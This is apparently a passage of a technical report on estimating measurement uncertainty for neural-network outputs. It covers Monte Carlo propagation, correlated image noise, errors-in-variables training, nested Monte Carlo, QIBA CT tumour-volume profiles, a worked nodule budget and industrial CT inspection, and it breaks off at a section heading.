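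The Monte Carlo method avoids the problem by running the network itself on each set of randomly drawn inputs. It also works when a tester can run the software but cannot see inside it. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, 1,000 runs give the standard uncertainty to about 2%, though estimating the ends of a 95% interval takes more runs. Thompson and McCrory checked the method against exact results for a small network that estimates the health of lithium cells. Increasing the number of runs from a thousand to a million reduced the error in the mean about 32-fold, consistent with the 1/√n rule. Their exact formulas apply only to networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs.

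Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, represent the inputs to larger networks as a mixture of normal distributions and propagate the mixture. This compromise takes less computation than Monte Carlo and can still reproduce a non-normal output distribution.

A laboratory that wants to use gradients because they are faster can first compare their results with those from Monte Carlo on a few dozen representative cases, including the smallest nodules and the noisiest scans.

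### Image noise that pixels share

Both methods require knowing how the input errors are related. In a CT image, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated because the software that builds the image mixes and smooths the detector readings. JCGM gives a similar example from spectroscopy, in which smoothing a signal creates covariances between previously independent values.

Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 10 brightness units, and a network's output depends on the average brightness of 100 pixels. If the noise is independent, the average has a standard uncertainty of 10/√100 = 1.0 unit. If the noise has a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of pixels, less of it cancels and the uncertainty is 4.6 units.

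Correlation has the opposite effect on a network that finds an edge from the difference between two adjacent pixels. The uncertainty of that difference is 14.1 units if the noise is independent, but only 6.3 units if the correlation is 0.8. Since a network may use both averages and edges, no single factor can correct a simulation with independent noise, so the noise samples need to be drawn with the right correlation.

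An image of half a million pixels has about 125 billion distinct covariances. A laboratory can account for them without listing them by adding noise to the raw detector readings and rebuilding the image for every Monte Carlo draw. JCGM describes the equivalent calculation for the spectrum, which combines the smoothing and the measurement in one model and so doesn't need the intermediate covariances. If the laboratory can't access the raw readings, it can scan a uniform phantom many times, subtract the average image from each scan, and use the differences as samples of real noise.

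A patient's scan is already noisy, so adding independent noise of equal strength raises the total to √2 times the usual level, and the network may respond differently to it. Repeated scans of a realistic phantom provide a check.

Some errors affect the whole image. If the stated pixel size is 1% too large, it is 1% too large everywhere, so each Monte Carlo run needs only one draw of this error for the entire image.

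The calculation itself can also omit correlations. *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) reviews methods that pass a mean and variance from layer to layer, including one that ignores correlations within each layer. That method treats the errors of two nodes as independent even when both nodes respond to the same noisy pixel.

### Training with noisy inputs

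The propagation methods take the trained network as it is. But noise in the training inputs has already affected its weights, for example by shrinking extreme values towards the mean. An errors-in-variables network allows for input noise both in training and in use. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, developed a Bayesian version at PTB. Ordinary training treats the recorded input x as exact, whereas theirs assumes an unknown true input z:

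x = z + input noise

y = f(z) + label noise

For each training example, the program draws several possible true inputs around x (five in the tests) and runs the network on each. It then adjusts the weights to make the label more probable on average over those inputs. For a new measurement, it again draws possible true inputs, along with possible weights, in this case by dropout.

Suppose the program draws two possible inputs for a nodule and runs each with two sets of weights. The first input gives 19.6 and 20.0 mm, and the second gives 20.4 and 20.8 mm. Changing the weights gives a variance of 0.04 mm² for each input. The averages for the two inputs, 19.8 and 20.6 mm, have a variance of 0.16 mm². The budget lists the square roots of these variances, 0.4 mm on the input line and 0.2 mm on the model line. The variances add to 0.20 mm², so u = 0.45 mm. A real calculation would use many more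 draws.

The measurand is the true diameter, so the variance of the label noise does not belong in this total. That variance would be needed to predict the value of another noisy label.

Martin and Elster tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true curve. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained that curve.

| Standard deviation of input noise | One input, ordinary | One input, errors-in-variables | Five inputs, ordinary | Five inputs, errors-in-variables |
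|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 97% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.07 | 82% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 91% | 42% | 79% |

The errors-in-variables intervals were much more reliable, although coverage still fell to 79% in the hardest case. The predictions were no more accurate, and training took about twice as long.

The method also needs the ratio of input noise to label noise. When the program learned both noise levels, it often reduced the input noise to zero, so the researchers fixed the ratio in advance. They knew how much noise they had added in the artificial tests, but a laboratory would have to work out the ratio from instrument certificates and repeated labels.

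*Unified Uncertainties* (2024) also builds input uncertainty into the network. On toy data, its uncertainty estimates were better than those from Monte Carlo sampling of the inputs. Both approaches still need calibration.

### The nested Monte Carlo method

The 2026 method of Angrisani and colleagues combines input and model uncertainty for an ordinary trained network. It has four steps:

1. Draw a value for every input from its probability distribution and run the network. Repeat this M times.
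2. For each of the M outputs, look up the correction and the model uncertainty at that point on the calibration diagram.
3. Draw Q values from the corresponding distribution, which represents the possible model errors.
4. Pool all M × Q values and summarise them as in ordinary Monte Carlo, taking the shortest range that holds 95% of them as the coverage interval.

If M is large, Q = 1 is enough, because each run then has its own random model error. A larger Q is useful when the network is slow, since drawing extra model errors does not require running it again.

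Unlike adding squares, the method gives the shape of the distribution. It also lets the model uncertainty vary across the range, so an input draw that leads to a less reliable part of the calibration diagram receives a larger model error.

The team applied the method to a power plant with gas and steam turbines. A network with two hidden layers of ten nodes estimated the electrical output from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and the vacuum in the steam condenser. In a second example, a network estimated the charge of a lithium battery from 300 successive readings each of voltage, current and temperature.

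| | Power plant | Battery charge |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 451.0 MW | 85.8% |
| Standard uncertainty from inputs | 1.5 MW | 1.4% |
| Standard uncertainty from model | 0.6 MW | 0.3% |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 1.7 MW | 1.5% |
| 95% interval, inputs only | 448.3 to 453.4 MW | 83.5 to 88.1% |
| 95% interval, squares added, normal distribution | 447.8 to 454.4 MW | 83.0 to 88.6% |
| 95% interval, nested Monte Carlo | 448.0 to 454.1 MW | 83.5 to 88.4% |

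The battery figures are in percentage points of charge. Squaring the rounded parts, adding them and taking the square root gives 1.6 MW for the plant and 1.4 percentage points for the battery. Both are slightly below the published totals, probably because of rounding. The calculation took less than a second for the plant, with smaller numbers of draws, and 5 to 10 minutes for the battery.

The nested method gave a plant interval 6.1 MW wide, compared with 6.6 MW for the normal distribution and 5.1 MW for the inputs alone. The shape of the distribution changed the width by about 8%, but a mistake in the model uncertainty could change it far more.

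### Testing the power-plant budget

The plant network had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 MW, nearly three times the combined uncertainty of 1.7 MW. If its errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.7 MW, an interval of the published width would contain the true output only about half the time.

The 4.7 MW figure is an average over the whole range and includes systematic errors that calibration can correct, so it need not equal the uncertainty at 451 MW. Even so, the gap is large enough to require an explanation.

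One likely cause is the confusion between a single output and the mean of 30. If 0.6 MW is the uncertainty of the mean, the scatter of one output is 0.6 × √30 = 3.3 MW. The combined uncertainty becomes:

√(1.5² + 3.3²) = 3.6 MW

With k = 2, the result would be 451.0 MW ± 7.2 MW. The model would contribute more uncertainty than the inputs, and the interval would be more than twice as wide as the published one.

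However, 3.6 MW could be too high, because the 3.3 MW may already include the effect of input noise. The team simulated measurement errors by adding 5% random noise to every input before training and calibration. For air pressure, 5% is about 50 mbar, which is more than the dataset's entire pressure range of 40 mbar. An ordinary electronic barometer has a far smaller error.

The 30 outputs at each calibration point therefore scattered partly because of this artificial noise. The team then added 1.5 MW for the instruments assumed in the actual measurement, which counts some input noise twice. If the artificial noise alone caused a scatter of 3.0 MW, subtracting it in quadrature from the total of 3.3 MW would leave 1.4 MW for the model.

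| Interpretation of the 0.6 MW | Model part | Combined with 1.5 MW from inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of one output | 0.6 MW | 1.6 MW |
| Uncertainty of a mean of 30, with no input noise in the scatter | 3.3 MW | 3.6 MW |
| Uncertainty of a mean of 30, with 3.0 MW of input noise in the scatter | 1.4 MW | 2.0 MW |

The team could settle the question by running the network on the original readings, without the added noise, and measuring how much the scatter falls. Until then, 1.7 MW is not a safe figure to use for a single prediction.

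The budget also omits the uncertainty of the reference values. If the plant's power meter could be wrong by up to 0.5% in either direction, the reference at 451 MW could be wrong by up to 2.3 MW. Dividing by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 1.3 MW, twice the published model part.

The battery budget has similar problems. If the model uncertainty of one output is 1.6% instead of 0.3%, the combined uncertainty rises from 1.5% to 2.1%. The team also rounded the reference charges to whole percentages, which adds a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√3 = 0.29%, about as large as the entire model contribution.

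The published algorithm also samples the inputs independently. A voltmeter that reads 1% high does so for all 300 readings, but independent draws make most of that error cancel. For a simple average of the readings, independent sampling would understate the error's effect by a factor of √300, or about 17. The battery network does not take a simple average, so the effect on the 1.4% is unknown.

### A template budget

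JCGM lists effects to consider in any measurement, including the definition of the measurand, approximations in the model, environmental conditions, drift, reference standards, sampling and correlations. It adds that evaluating several effects together is often more practical than evaluating each one separately. Calibrating a network evaluates several effects together, because the scatter of the network's outputs reflects imperfect training data, the choice of model and the fitted weights.

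The template below uses illustrative values for a 20 mm nodule. The last column shows whether an error is the same in two scans of the same nodule on one scanner, which matters for measuring growth.

| Contribution | Where the value comes from | u (mm) | Same in both scans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the diameter | Repeated readings under a written definition | 0.20 | Mostly |
| Image noise | Repeated scans, or Monte Carlo with correlated noise | 0.30 | No |
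| Pixel size | Scanner calibration | 0.10 | Yes |
| Model error for one output | Calibration scatter, after removing image noise and random reference error | 0.50 | Partly |
| Calibration line | Uncertainties and covariance of its slope and intercept | 0.10 | Yes |
| Error shared by the reference values | Certificate, or comparison with an independent method | 0.15 | Yes |
| Difference between phantom and patient | Commutability test | 0.30 | Mostly |
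| Changes since calibration | Repeated checks over time | 0.20 | No |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | **Root of the sum of squares** | **0.74** | |

With k = 2, the diameter is 20.0 mm ± 1.5 mm. A laboratory can keep most values in the budget fixed between calibrations, but image noise and model error may need new values for each scan. Schmitt points out that a learned measurement's uncertainty can change with every new input, whereas a conventional budget usually gives one value for all future measurements. The documentation should show which entries are fixed and which are evaluated for each scan.

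**Double counting** happens most easily with image noise. Calibration on real scans would give a scatter of √(0.50² + 0.30²) = 0.58 mm, which already includes the 0.30 mm of noise. Entering 0.58 mm on the model line and 0.30 mm again on the noise line would raise the total from 0.74 to 0.80 mm. The laboratory can either subtract the noise, as the template does, or use the whole scatter and leave the noise line empty. The second option is valid only if the new scans are as noisy as the calibration scans.

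Omitting the reference uncertainty is more dangerous because it makes the result look more certain than it is. Random errors in the reference values increase the calibration scatter, but an error common to all the values does not. The laboratory therefore has to take the uncertainty due to a shared error from the certificate or an independent method.

Ignoring correlation can make an uncertainty too small or too large. JCGM gives an example in which a laboratory finds the bromide content of water by dividing the intercept of a fitted line by its slope. The result is 96.4 mg/g with a standard uncertainty of 1.2 mg/g, but ignoring the covariance of the slope and intercept lowers the calculated uncertainty to 0.9 mg/g. The same mistake can occur when a laboratory corrects a network's outputs with a calibration line.

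For nodule growth, by contrast, ignoring correlation overstates the uncertainty. Treating all the errors in two scans as independent gives the difference a standard uncertainty of √2 × 0.74 = 1.05 mm. This falls to 0.87 mm if the errors marked "yes" or "mostly" cancel completely, and to 0.51 mm if the model error also cancels. The laboratory can find out how much of the model error cancels by scanning the same patients twice before their nodules can grow.

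## Worked case: measuring tumour volume on CT

The template budget used illustrative values. For lung tumours on CT, researchers have measured or estimated several of the contributions to uncertainty, and a detailed specification sets out how precise a volume measurement should be. This case therefore shows how much of a real budget existing evidence can fill.

### The QIBA profile

The Radiological Society of North America set up the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA) in 2007 to make measurements more consistent across scanners and hospitals. The most complete specification for measuring tumour size is QIBA's *CT Tumor Volume Change for Advanced Disease (CTV-AD)* (2022). This document, called a profile, lists requirements for scanners, software and staff, and states the precision expected at hospitals that meet all of them.

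QIBA no longer exists in its original form. According to RSNA (2023), a new Quantitative Imaging Committee took over its governance on 22 December 2023, and the published profiles remained available. An independent successor, the Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition, started in November 2025. Carey reports in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that the coalition has 15 active committees and more than 300 volunteers. It plans guidelines covering the whole process from scan to result.

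The profile's claims apply to lung tumours with clear edges and a longest diameter of 10 to 100 mm, scanned in slices 0.5 to 2.5 mm thick. The same radiologist must measure both scans with the same software, and must remeasure the first scan if someone else measured it originally. The two scans may come from different scanners.

QIBA expresses precision as the within-tumour coefficient of variation (wCV), the standard deviation of repeated measurements of one tumour divided by its volume. If two measurements have independent errors with a relative standard uncertainty w, their difference has a standard uncertainty of √2 × w. For a tumour that has not changed, 95% of differences therefore lie within:

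1.96 × √2 × w = 2.77w

This limit is called the repeatability coefficient if the conditions stay the same, and the reproducibility coefficient if something such as the scanner changes. It gives QIBA's smallest detectable changes:

| Longest diameter | wCV | 2.77 × wCV | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–34 mm | 14.1% | 39.1% | 39% |
| 35–49 mm | 10.3% | 28.5% | 29% |
| 50–100 mm | 8.5% | 23.5% | 24% |

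QIBA calls these claims a hypothesis, based on published studies and its own preparatory work. As of 2022, studies that strictly followed the profile had not yet fully confirmed them.

The symmetric limits are also approximate. Volume errors tend to be proportional to volume, so applying the 2.77 factor to the logarithm of the volume is more natural. For the smallest class, the limits then become +48% and −32%. For an unchanged tumour, the published limits of ±39% would falsely indicate growth 5% of the time and shrinkage 0.7% of the time, instead of 2.5% each.

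The profile also estimates the smallest detectable change under other conditions:

| What differs between the two scans | 10–34 mm | 35–49 mm | Over 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 14% | 8% |
| Scanner (the claim) | 39% | 29% | 24% |
| Scanner and radiologist | 120% | 33% | 24% |
| Scanner and software | 80% | 65% | 43% |
| Scanner, radiologist and software | 139% | 67% | 43% |

Changing the radiologist adds more uncertainty to the measured volume than changing the software when the tumour is small, but less when it is large. A network that outlines the tumour without human editing could avoid much of the uncertainty due to the radiologist, but replacing that network with another would count as a change of software.

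### From two volumes to a decision

QIBA gives this 95% interval for a change from volume Y₁ to volume Y₂:

(Y₂ − Y₁) ± 1.96 × √((Y₁w₁)² + (Y₂w₂)²)

Suppose a tumour grows from 34 to 268 cm³, or from about 40 to 80 mm in diameter. The first volume has a wCV of 10.3% and the second 8.5%, so their standard uncertainties are 3.5 and 22.8 cm³. The growth is 234 ± 45 cm³ (189 to 279 cm³). Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second volume.

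The interval does not include systematic error. If the software reads every volume 5% high, it also overstates the growth by 5%, or about 12 cm³. The ratio of the two volumes would not change.

For small tumours, this formula can contradict the 39% rule. If a tumour measures 1,000 mm³ and then 1,400 mm³, its apparent growth of 40% is just above the limit, but the interval is 400 ± 475 mm³, which includes zero. The results differ because the 39% rule applies the uncertainty of the first volume to both measurements, while the interval uses a larger uncertainty for the larger volume. The interval excludes zero only when growth reaches 50%, so a hospital should choose one rule in advance.

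Doctors usually judge a tumour's response to treatment by its diameter. Under RECIST 1.1, the most widely used criteria, a 20% increase counts as progression and a 30% decrease as a response. For a sphere:

1.2³ = 1.73, an increase of 73% in volume

0.7³ = 0.34, a decrease of 66% in volume

Both changes are well above the 39% that QIBA considers detectable in small tumours. A 39% increase in volume corresponds to only a 12% increase in diameter, so volume measurements could reveal growth earlier. Malignant solid nodules had a median volume doubling time of 248 days in a Korean study cited in *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe* (Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a tumour grows by 39% in about 118 days and by 73% in about 196 days.

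This advantage depends on consistent measurement. If the scanner, radiologist and software all change, the smallest detectable change for a small tumour is 139%, so a 73% increase could be measurement error. A detectable change may also not be important, and QIBA notes that there are no validated response criteria based on volume.

### Three tests for the software

QIBA tests measurement software in three ways, each aimed at a different kind of error.

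The first test uses a digital phantom with one spherical and one box-shaped tumour. Both stand out sharply from a uniform background, so almost any software can find their edges. The computed volumes must be within 5% of the true values. This checks the software's arithmetic but hardly tests the network's ability to outline a real tumour.

The second test uses 31 patient cases, each with one tumour scanned twice. Eleven fail the profile's image requirements, for example because the tumour's edge is indistinct, so only the other 20 count. The repeatability coefficient must be below 16% overall, and below 21% for the 14 smallest tumours and for the 6 largest. These limits are stricter than the 39% claim because the claim also allows for a change of scanner.

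Twenty tumours give only a rough estimate of the coefficient, with a relative uncertainty of about 1/√40, or 16%. Software with a true coefficient of 20% would therefore still have about a one-in-nine chance of scoring below the overall limit. For the six largest tumours, the relative uncertainty is 29%.

The third test uses a chest phantom with synthetic tumours, to check bias and linearity. The tumours are spherical, ovoid or lobulated, and 10 to 40 mm in diameter. Three scans of seven tumours on one scanner and six on another give 39 measurements. The permitted bias depends on the result of the second test:

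| Repeatability coefficient | Permitted overall bias |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 13% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 0% |

The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the bias and compares its worse end with the permitted value. The calculation treats the 39 measurements as independent, but three scans of one tumour are likely to share much of their error, so the interval may be too narrow.

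To check linearity, the tester plots the logarithm of the measured volume against that of the true volume, and the slope must lie between 0.98 and 1.02. A 40 mm sphere has 64 times the volume of a 10 mm one, and a slope of 0.98 would understate that ratio by 8%. The test should therefore detect a network that strongly shrinks extreme values towards the mean.

The synthetic tumours may not be commutable with patients' tumours, and none of them is spiculated or irregular. The choice of limits depends partly on judgement. Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* that low-dose scans still lack standardised quality-control criteria.

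### A missing factor of 2

The formula printed for the second test appears to contain a mistake. For each tumour, the tester calculates d, the difference between the logarithms of the two volumes. The profile then gives:

wCV = √(Σd²/N)

Both volumes contribute to d, so its variance is twice the variance of a single measurement. The formula should therefore be:

wCV = √(Σd²/(2N))

*EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating imaging in radiopharmaceutical therapy, includes this correction by dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2.

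Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 10%. About 95% of them should lie within 1.96 × 10% = 19.6%. The corrected formula gives a wCV of 7.1% and a repeatability coefficient of 2.77 × 7.1% = 19.6%, as expected. The printed formula gives a wCV of 10% and a coefficient of 27.7%, because it counts the factor of √2 twice.

The mistake makes the test too strict, because software must have a true coefficient below 11.3% to score below 16% with the printed formula. QIBA supplied a spreadsheet for the calculation, and a tester can find out which formula the spreadsheet uses by entering the same 10% example.

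### When the test cases are not new

QIBA asks testers to report whether developers used any of the repeat-scan cases to build the software. It calls such use undesirable but says it may be unavoidable until more datasets exist. Reporting this use does not correct the test result. A network trained on both scans of a tumour, with nearly the same volume as the label for each, could learn to give matching volumes for that patient, while its repeatability on new patients might be much worse.

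The test files are also harder to obtain than they were in 2022. QIBA (2023) said that its data warehouse, which hosted the files for all three tests, would close on 15 December 2023, and planned to ask which datasets were still needed for the profiles. Some related data are stored elsewhere, such as *QIBA VolCT Group 1B Round 2 No Change Size Measurements* (2020) in The Cancer Imaging Archive. A hospital's own repeat scans would be better evidence for a network anyway, provided the developer never had access to them.

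### What the challenge studies found

Two public challenges compared software from industry and universities. *Algorithm Variability in the Estimation of Lung Nodule Volume* (Athelogou, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports the first, which tested ten semi-automated algorithms on synthetic tumours in a chest phantom. For tumours that met the QIBA criteria, 84% of the measured volumes were within 15% of the true value, and individual algorithms ranged from 66% to 93%. Across all tumours, 61% of the measured volumes were within 15%.

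Repeatability was much better for larger tumours:

| Nominal diameter | Average bias | wCV |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | +21.2% | 12.7% |
| 8 mm | −0.1% | 7.5% |
| 10 mm | −0.7% | 5.6% |
| 20 mm | −3.7% | 2.9% |
| 40 mm | −1.2% | 1.1% |

The small average biases partly reflect errors that cancelled between algorithms. For lobulated tumours, algorithms that allowed no manual correction overestimated volume by 10.8% on average and those that allowed it underestimated volume by 6.9%, so the overall average bias was only +2.0%. For irregular tumours, which the profile's phantom test leaves out, both groups underestimated volume, by 20.7% on average.

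In the second challenge, Buckler, Danagoulian and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-Method Performance Study of Tumor Volumetry Assessment on Computed Tomography Test-Retest Data*, compared twelve algorithms on repeat scans of tumours in 31 patients. Repeatability coefficients ranged from 13% to 100%, and nine algorithms met precision requirements similar to QIBA's. The summary's claim that any of these nine can measure a change to within ±14% is too optimistic, because the nine lowest coefficients in the detailed results range from 13% to 24%. Only four are below the 16% limit of the 2022 profile, though these results pool all the tumours, including those the profile excludes.

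Differences between algorithms were larger than differences between repeat scans. The reproducibility coefficient was 58% for the four best algorithms, 70% for all that met the repeatability requirement, and 84% when Buckler and colleagues excluded only the worst. If a hospital changes its software between two scans, an unchanged tumour could therefore appear to grow by nearly 73%, the volume increase that corresponds to progression under RECIST. The best algorithms were interchangeable only for tumours larger than about 40 mm.

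Between one-fifth and one-half of the total variation came from sources other than the algorithms. Better software cannot remove this variation, because it includes real differences between the two scans. Human editing improved the results for larger tumours but not for smaller ones.

### Small nodules in lung screening

The European Society of Thoracic Imaging assumes a repeatability coefficient of 15% for well-segmented nodules, which are those the software has outlined accurately. Prokop and colleagues explain that older software had coefficients of 20% to 25%, but that a study of well-segmented nodules found an upper limit of 13.4%. The society's 15% is close to QIBA's 16% limit for software but lower than the 28% QIBA estimates for small tumours measured under unchanged conditions, so the two organisations disagree about how precise routine measurements are.

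For a nodule of 100 mm³, or 5.8 mm in diameter, a 15% coefficient means a single volume measurement gives the diameter to within 0.2 mm. A single manual diameter is uncertain by ±1.1 mm, and the average of three perpendicular diameters by ±0.6 mm. These figures cover repeatability but not systematic error.

Even a precise volume gives a poor estimate of growth rate over a short period. The doubling time is:

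doubling time = t × ln 2/ln(V/V₀)

Here V₀ and V are the volumes before and after a time t. A nodule with a true doubling time of 400 days grows by 17% in 90 days, slightly more than the 15% coefficient. The 95% interval for its doubling time at that point is about 200 days to 29 years. After one year, the interval narrows to about 320 to 520 days.

The society therefore sets stricter limits for early scans. At three months, growth counts as substantial only if the doubling time is below 250 days, which means a volume increase of more than about 28%. At a year or more, the limit is 500 days. If the volume software had a major update between scans, the hospital should measure the earlier scan again with the new version.

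### Why a network's perfect agreement means little

Identical outputs from a frozen network for the same image show that the software has no random step, not that the tumour measurement is perfectly repeatable. Each repeated measurement has to include a new scan, because the patient's position, the patient's breathing and the image noise differ slightly between scans.

Measured volume can vary much more between scans than within or between operators. AuntMinnieEurope's *3D volumetry shows promise in lung but requires care* reports variation of less than 1% within and between operators, but 20% between scans. A network that removes operator variation would therefore leave the total variation almost unchanged.

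*Repeatability of Semi-Quantitative and Volumetric Features from Artificial-Intelligence-Guided Lesion Segmentation* (2026) provides evidence from a different type of scan, PET/CT. Twenty-two men with metastatic prostate cancer each had two scans within a week, with no tumour treatment in between. PET shows where a radioactive tracer collects, and a neural network outlined 297 lesions from this signal. Staff then removed false detections in healthy organs.

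Tracer uptake and lesion volume both varied by roughly 30% to 40% in either direction between the scans, and volume was less repeatable. The variation in uptake was similar to that found earlier with manual outlines on the same patients. According to the paper, the network eliminates variation between and within readers, but this did not clearly improve repeatability from scan to scan. The variation rose abruptly for the smallest lesions, probably because they contain so few image elements that adding or removing a few changes the volume a lot.

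The paper also suggests that when nobody can know a lesion's true volume, repeatability may be the best way to judge an algorithm. Used alone, this criterion would favour a useless network that reported 1,000 mm³ for every tumour, because its repeatability coefficient would be a perfect zero. Networks that shrink their estimates towards the average have a milder form of this fault, because shrinkage also reduces the difference between repeat measurements. QIBA's linearity test is therefore needed alongside its repeatability test.

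Some studies summarise repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of total variance that comes from real differences between tumours. *PET Tumour Segmentation in Head and Neck Cancer* (2026) warns that this coefficient is higher when tumours vary widely in size. Suppose the middle 95% of volumes span a factor of 100 and each measurement has a wCV of 30%. The coefficient, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is then about 0.94, which many researchers would call excellent. The smallest detectable change is still 83% (2.77 × 30%).

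Percentages can exaggerate small differences when a volume is close to zero. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* (2026) found high repeatability for a network's measurements of several features, including coronary calcium. Yet a change in calcium volume from 3 to 9 mm³ is a 200% difference. An uncertainty in cubic millimetres is more useful for values this small.

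### What recent networks contribute

*A Machine Learning Approach to Volumetric Computations of Solid Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) reports a network trained and tested on 364 cases from Shanghai Chest Hospital. The mean absolute difference between its volumes and those from a manual reference method was 8.0%. If the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, their standard deviation is about 10%. These figures measure agreement with the manual method at one hospital, so they do not include any error that the network and the manual method share.

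Other researchers estimate uncertainty for individual lesions. In *Advances in Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis*, Schott (2025) compared ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation for outlining metastases. Test-time augmentation runs the network on several slightly altered copies of a scan and uses the spread of the results as an uncertainty. Schott tested whether the methods respond to added noise and identify false detections. These checks are useful, but Schott did not carry the uncertainty of an outline into clinical quantities, leaving that for future work.

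A laboratory can estimate the volume uncertainty from such outlines by calculating the volume from each complete outline and taking the standard deviation of the volumes. This preserves the correlations between neighbouring image elements. If the whole edge of a 12 mm nodule moves outwards by 0.2 mm, its volume rises by about 10%, whereas independent errors along the edge would almost cancel.

*Deep Learning Quality Control for RECIST-Oriented Assessment* (Ibrahim, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to predict how much readers will disagree about a lesion's diameter on CT. Such predictions could direct difficult lesions to a second reader, but they do not measure the error of a network that estimates volume.

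### A budget for a 12 mm nodule

Suppose a network measures a smooth, solid nodule as 905 mm³, the volume of a sphere 12 mm in diameter. The hospital has not calibrated the network on its own scanner, so it relies on published values. The budget expresses each standard uncertainty as a percentage of the volume.

| Contribution | u | Status of the evidence | Same in a second scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
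| Variation between scans | 5.4% | Based on measurements with other software | No |
| Network's error for this nodule | 8.4% | Measured for one network at one hospital | Partly |
| Make and model of scanner | 9.8% | Estimated by QIBA | Yes, on the same model |
| Slice thickness | Included above | Measured in 23 cases | Yes, with the same settings |
| Definition of the edge | 5.0% | Assumed | Mostly |
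| Error shared by the manual references | 5.0% | Assumed | Yes |
| Pixel size | 1.5% | Assumed | Yes |
| Changes since the reference study | 3.0% | Assumed | No |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | **16%** | | |

The first value is the European society's 15% divided by 2.77. It would be too low for some nodules, because AuntMinnieEurope reports that the measured volume of a small nodule can vary by more than 30% during a heartbeat. Treating this variation as a uniform distribution 30% wide gives a standard uncertainty of 30/√12 = 8.7%. Adding this in quadrature raises the first value to 10.2% for a nodule whose measured volume varies this much.

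The second value comes from the Shanghai network. Its 10% standard deviation already includes variation between scans, so removing that part leaves √(10² − 5.4²) = 8.4%. This may be too high because it still includes random error in the manual references. It may also be too low for a different hospital or network.

The scanner value comes from the difference between QIBA's 39% and 28% limits:

√(39² − 28²)/2.77 = 9.8%

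This calculation assumes that the contributions are independent, so their variances add. QIBA makes the same assumption and says that nobody has tested it. The Shanghai data may also contain some scanner variation, in which case the budget includes it twice.

Slice thickness has no separate value because the scanner line probably includes its effect. In *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible*, volumes from 1.5 mm slices were 2.2% above the average for all thicknesses, and those from 5 mm slices were 4.2% below it. According to *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry*, slice thickness and the reconstruction algorithm are the main causes of variation between scans when scanning conditions differ.

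The remaining values are assumptions. An uncertainty of 0.2 mm in the diameter gives 5% in volume, and the budget includes this 5% twice, once for the definition of the edge and once for a bias shared by the people who made the manual references. An uncertainty of 0.5% in the pixel size gives 1.5% in volume. The 3% for later changes is a placeholder until the hospital has its own records.

With k = 2, the nodule's volume is 905 ± 290 mm³, and its diameter is 12.0 ± 1.3 mm. The four assumed values account for about a quarter of the combined variance. Doubling all four would raise the combined standard uncertainty from 16% to 21%. The result is not yet traceable, because the reference volumes come from manual outlines.

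The most useful next step is to calibrate the network on the hospital's own scanner. If this eliminated the scanner contribution, the combined standard uncertainty would fall to 12.7%. Repeat scans of the hospital's patients would replace the first line with a direct measurement.

If the hospital measures growth with the same scanner, settings and network, the shared errors cancel, and most of the network's error for an unchanged nodule should cancel too. The variation between scans and the later changes remain, and together they give √(5.4² + 3.0²) = 6.2% per scan. The smallest detectable change is then 2.77 × 6.2% = 17%.

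How much the nodule has grown is less certain than whether it has grown, because the network may make a different error on the new shape. Suppose the measured volume rises by 50%. With k = 2, the interval for the growth is 24% to 76% if the network's error cancels completely, and 6% to 94% if it does not cancel at all.

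## Worked case: sizing flaws and accepting parts in industrial inspection

A factory inspection usually ends with a fixed rule, unlike a tumour volume measurement, which informs a doctor's judgement. Parts with flaws below the limit go to the customer, and those with larger flaws go to repair or scrap. The inspector must first find the flaw and then measure it. An uncertainty budget covers only the measurement, so the risk of missing the flaw needs to be assessed separately.

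### How networks enter inspection

In industrial CT, a part turns between an X-ray source and a detector, and a computer builds a 3D image from X-ray pictures taken at different angles, called projections. Software then locates the boundary between metal and air, traditionally with a brightness threshold. Most dimensions depend on where the software places that boundary. In their 2026 review for CIRP, the International Academy for Production Engineering, Lanza and colleagues describe networks that cope better with poor images. One still outlined pores in 3D-printed polymer parts well when the number of projections fell from 1,572 to 99, while a conventional threshold did not. Another measured flaws in weld seams to within 0.1 mm of manual measurements, although those may themselves differ from the true sizes.

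Many networks only label each voxel, the 3D equivalent of a pixel, as metal or air, so the boundary could lie anywhere within a voxel. If voxels are 0.25 mm wide, the standard uncertainty of a single edge point is 0.25 mm/√12 ≈ 0.07 mm. According to the thesis *Fast surface determination method based on X-ray CT simulation*, the lack of sub-pixel edge detection has kept deep learning out of CT metrology. Some newer networks avoid the problem by predicting each voxel's distance from the surface.

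In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends sound into the metal and records the echoes. Many networks only detect flaws, which *Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* (2021) describes as a yes-or-no task. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (2021) applies such a network to scans of nuclear fuel channels. The network needs to mark only one point on each flaw, because an analyst determines the flaw's length and width. Such a network is not a learned estimator, since the analyst makes the measurement. By contrast, Catalucci and Savio (2026), in *Metrological validation of a deep learning pipeline for in-line detection*, use one process to both find and measure surface defects from laser data.

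### Tracing the turbine-blade figure

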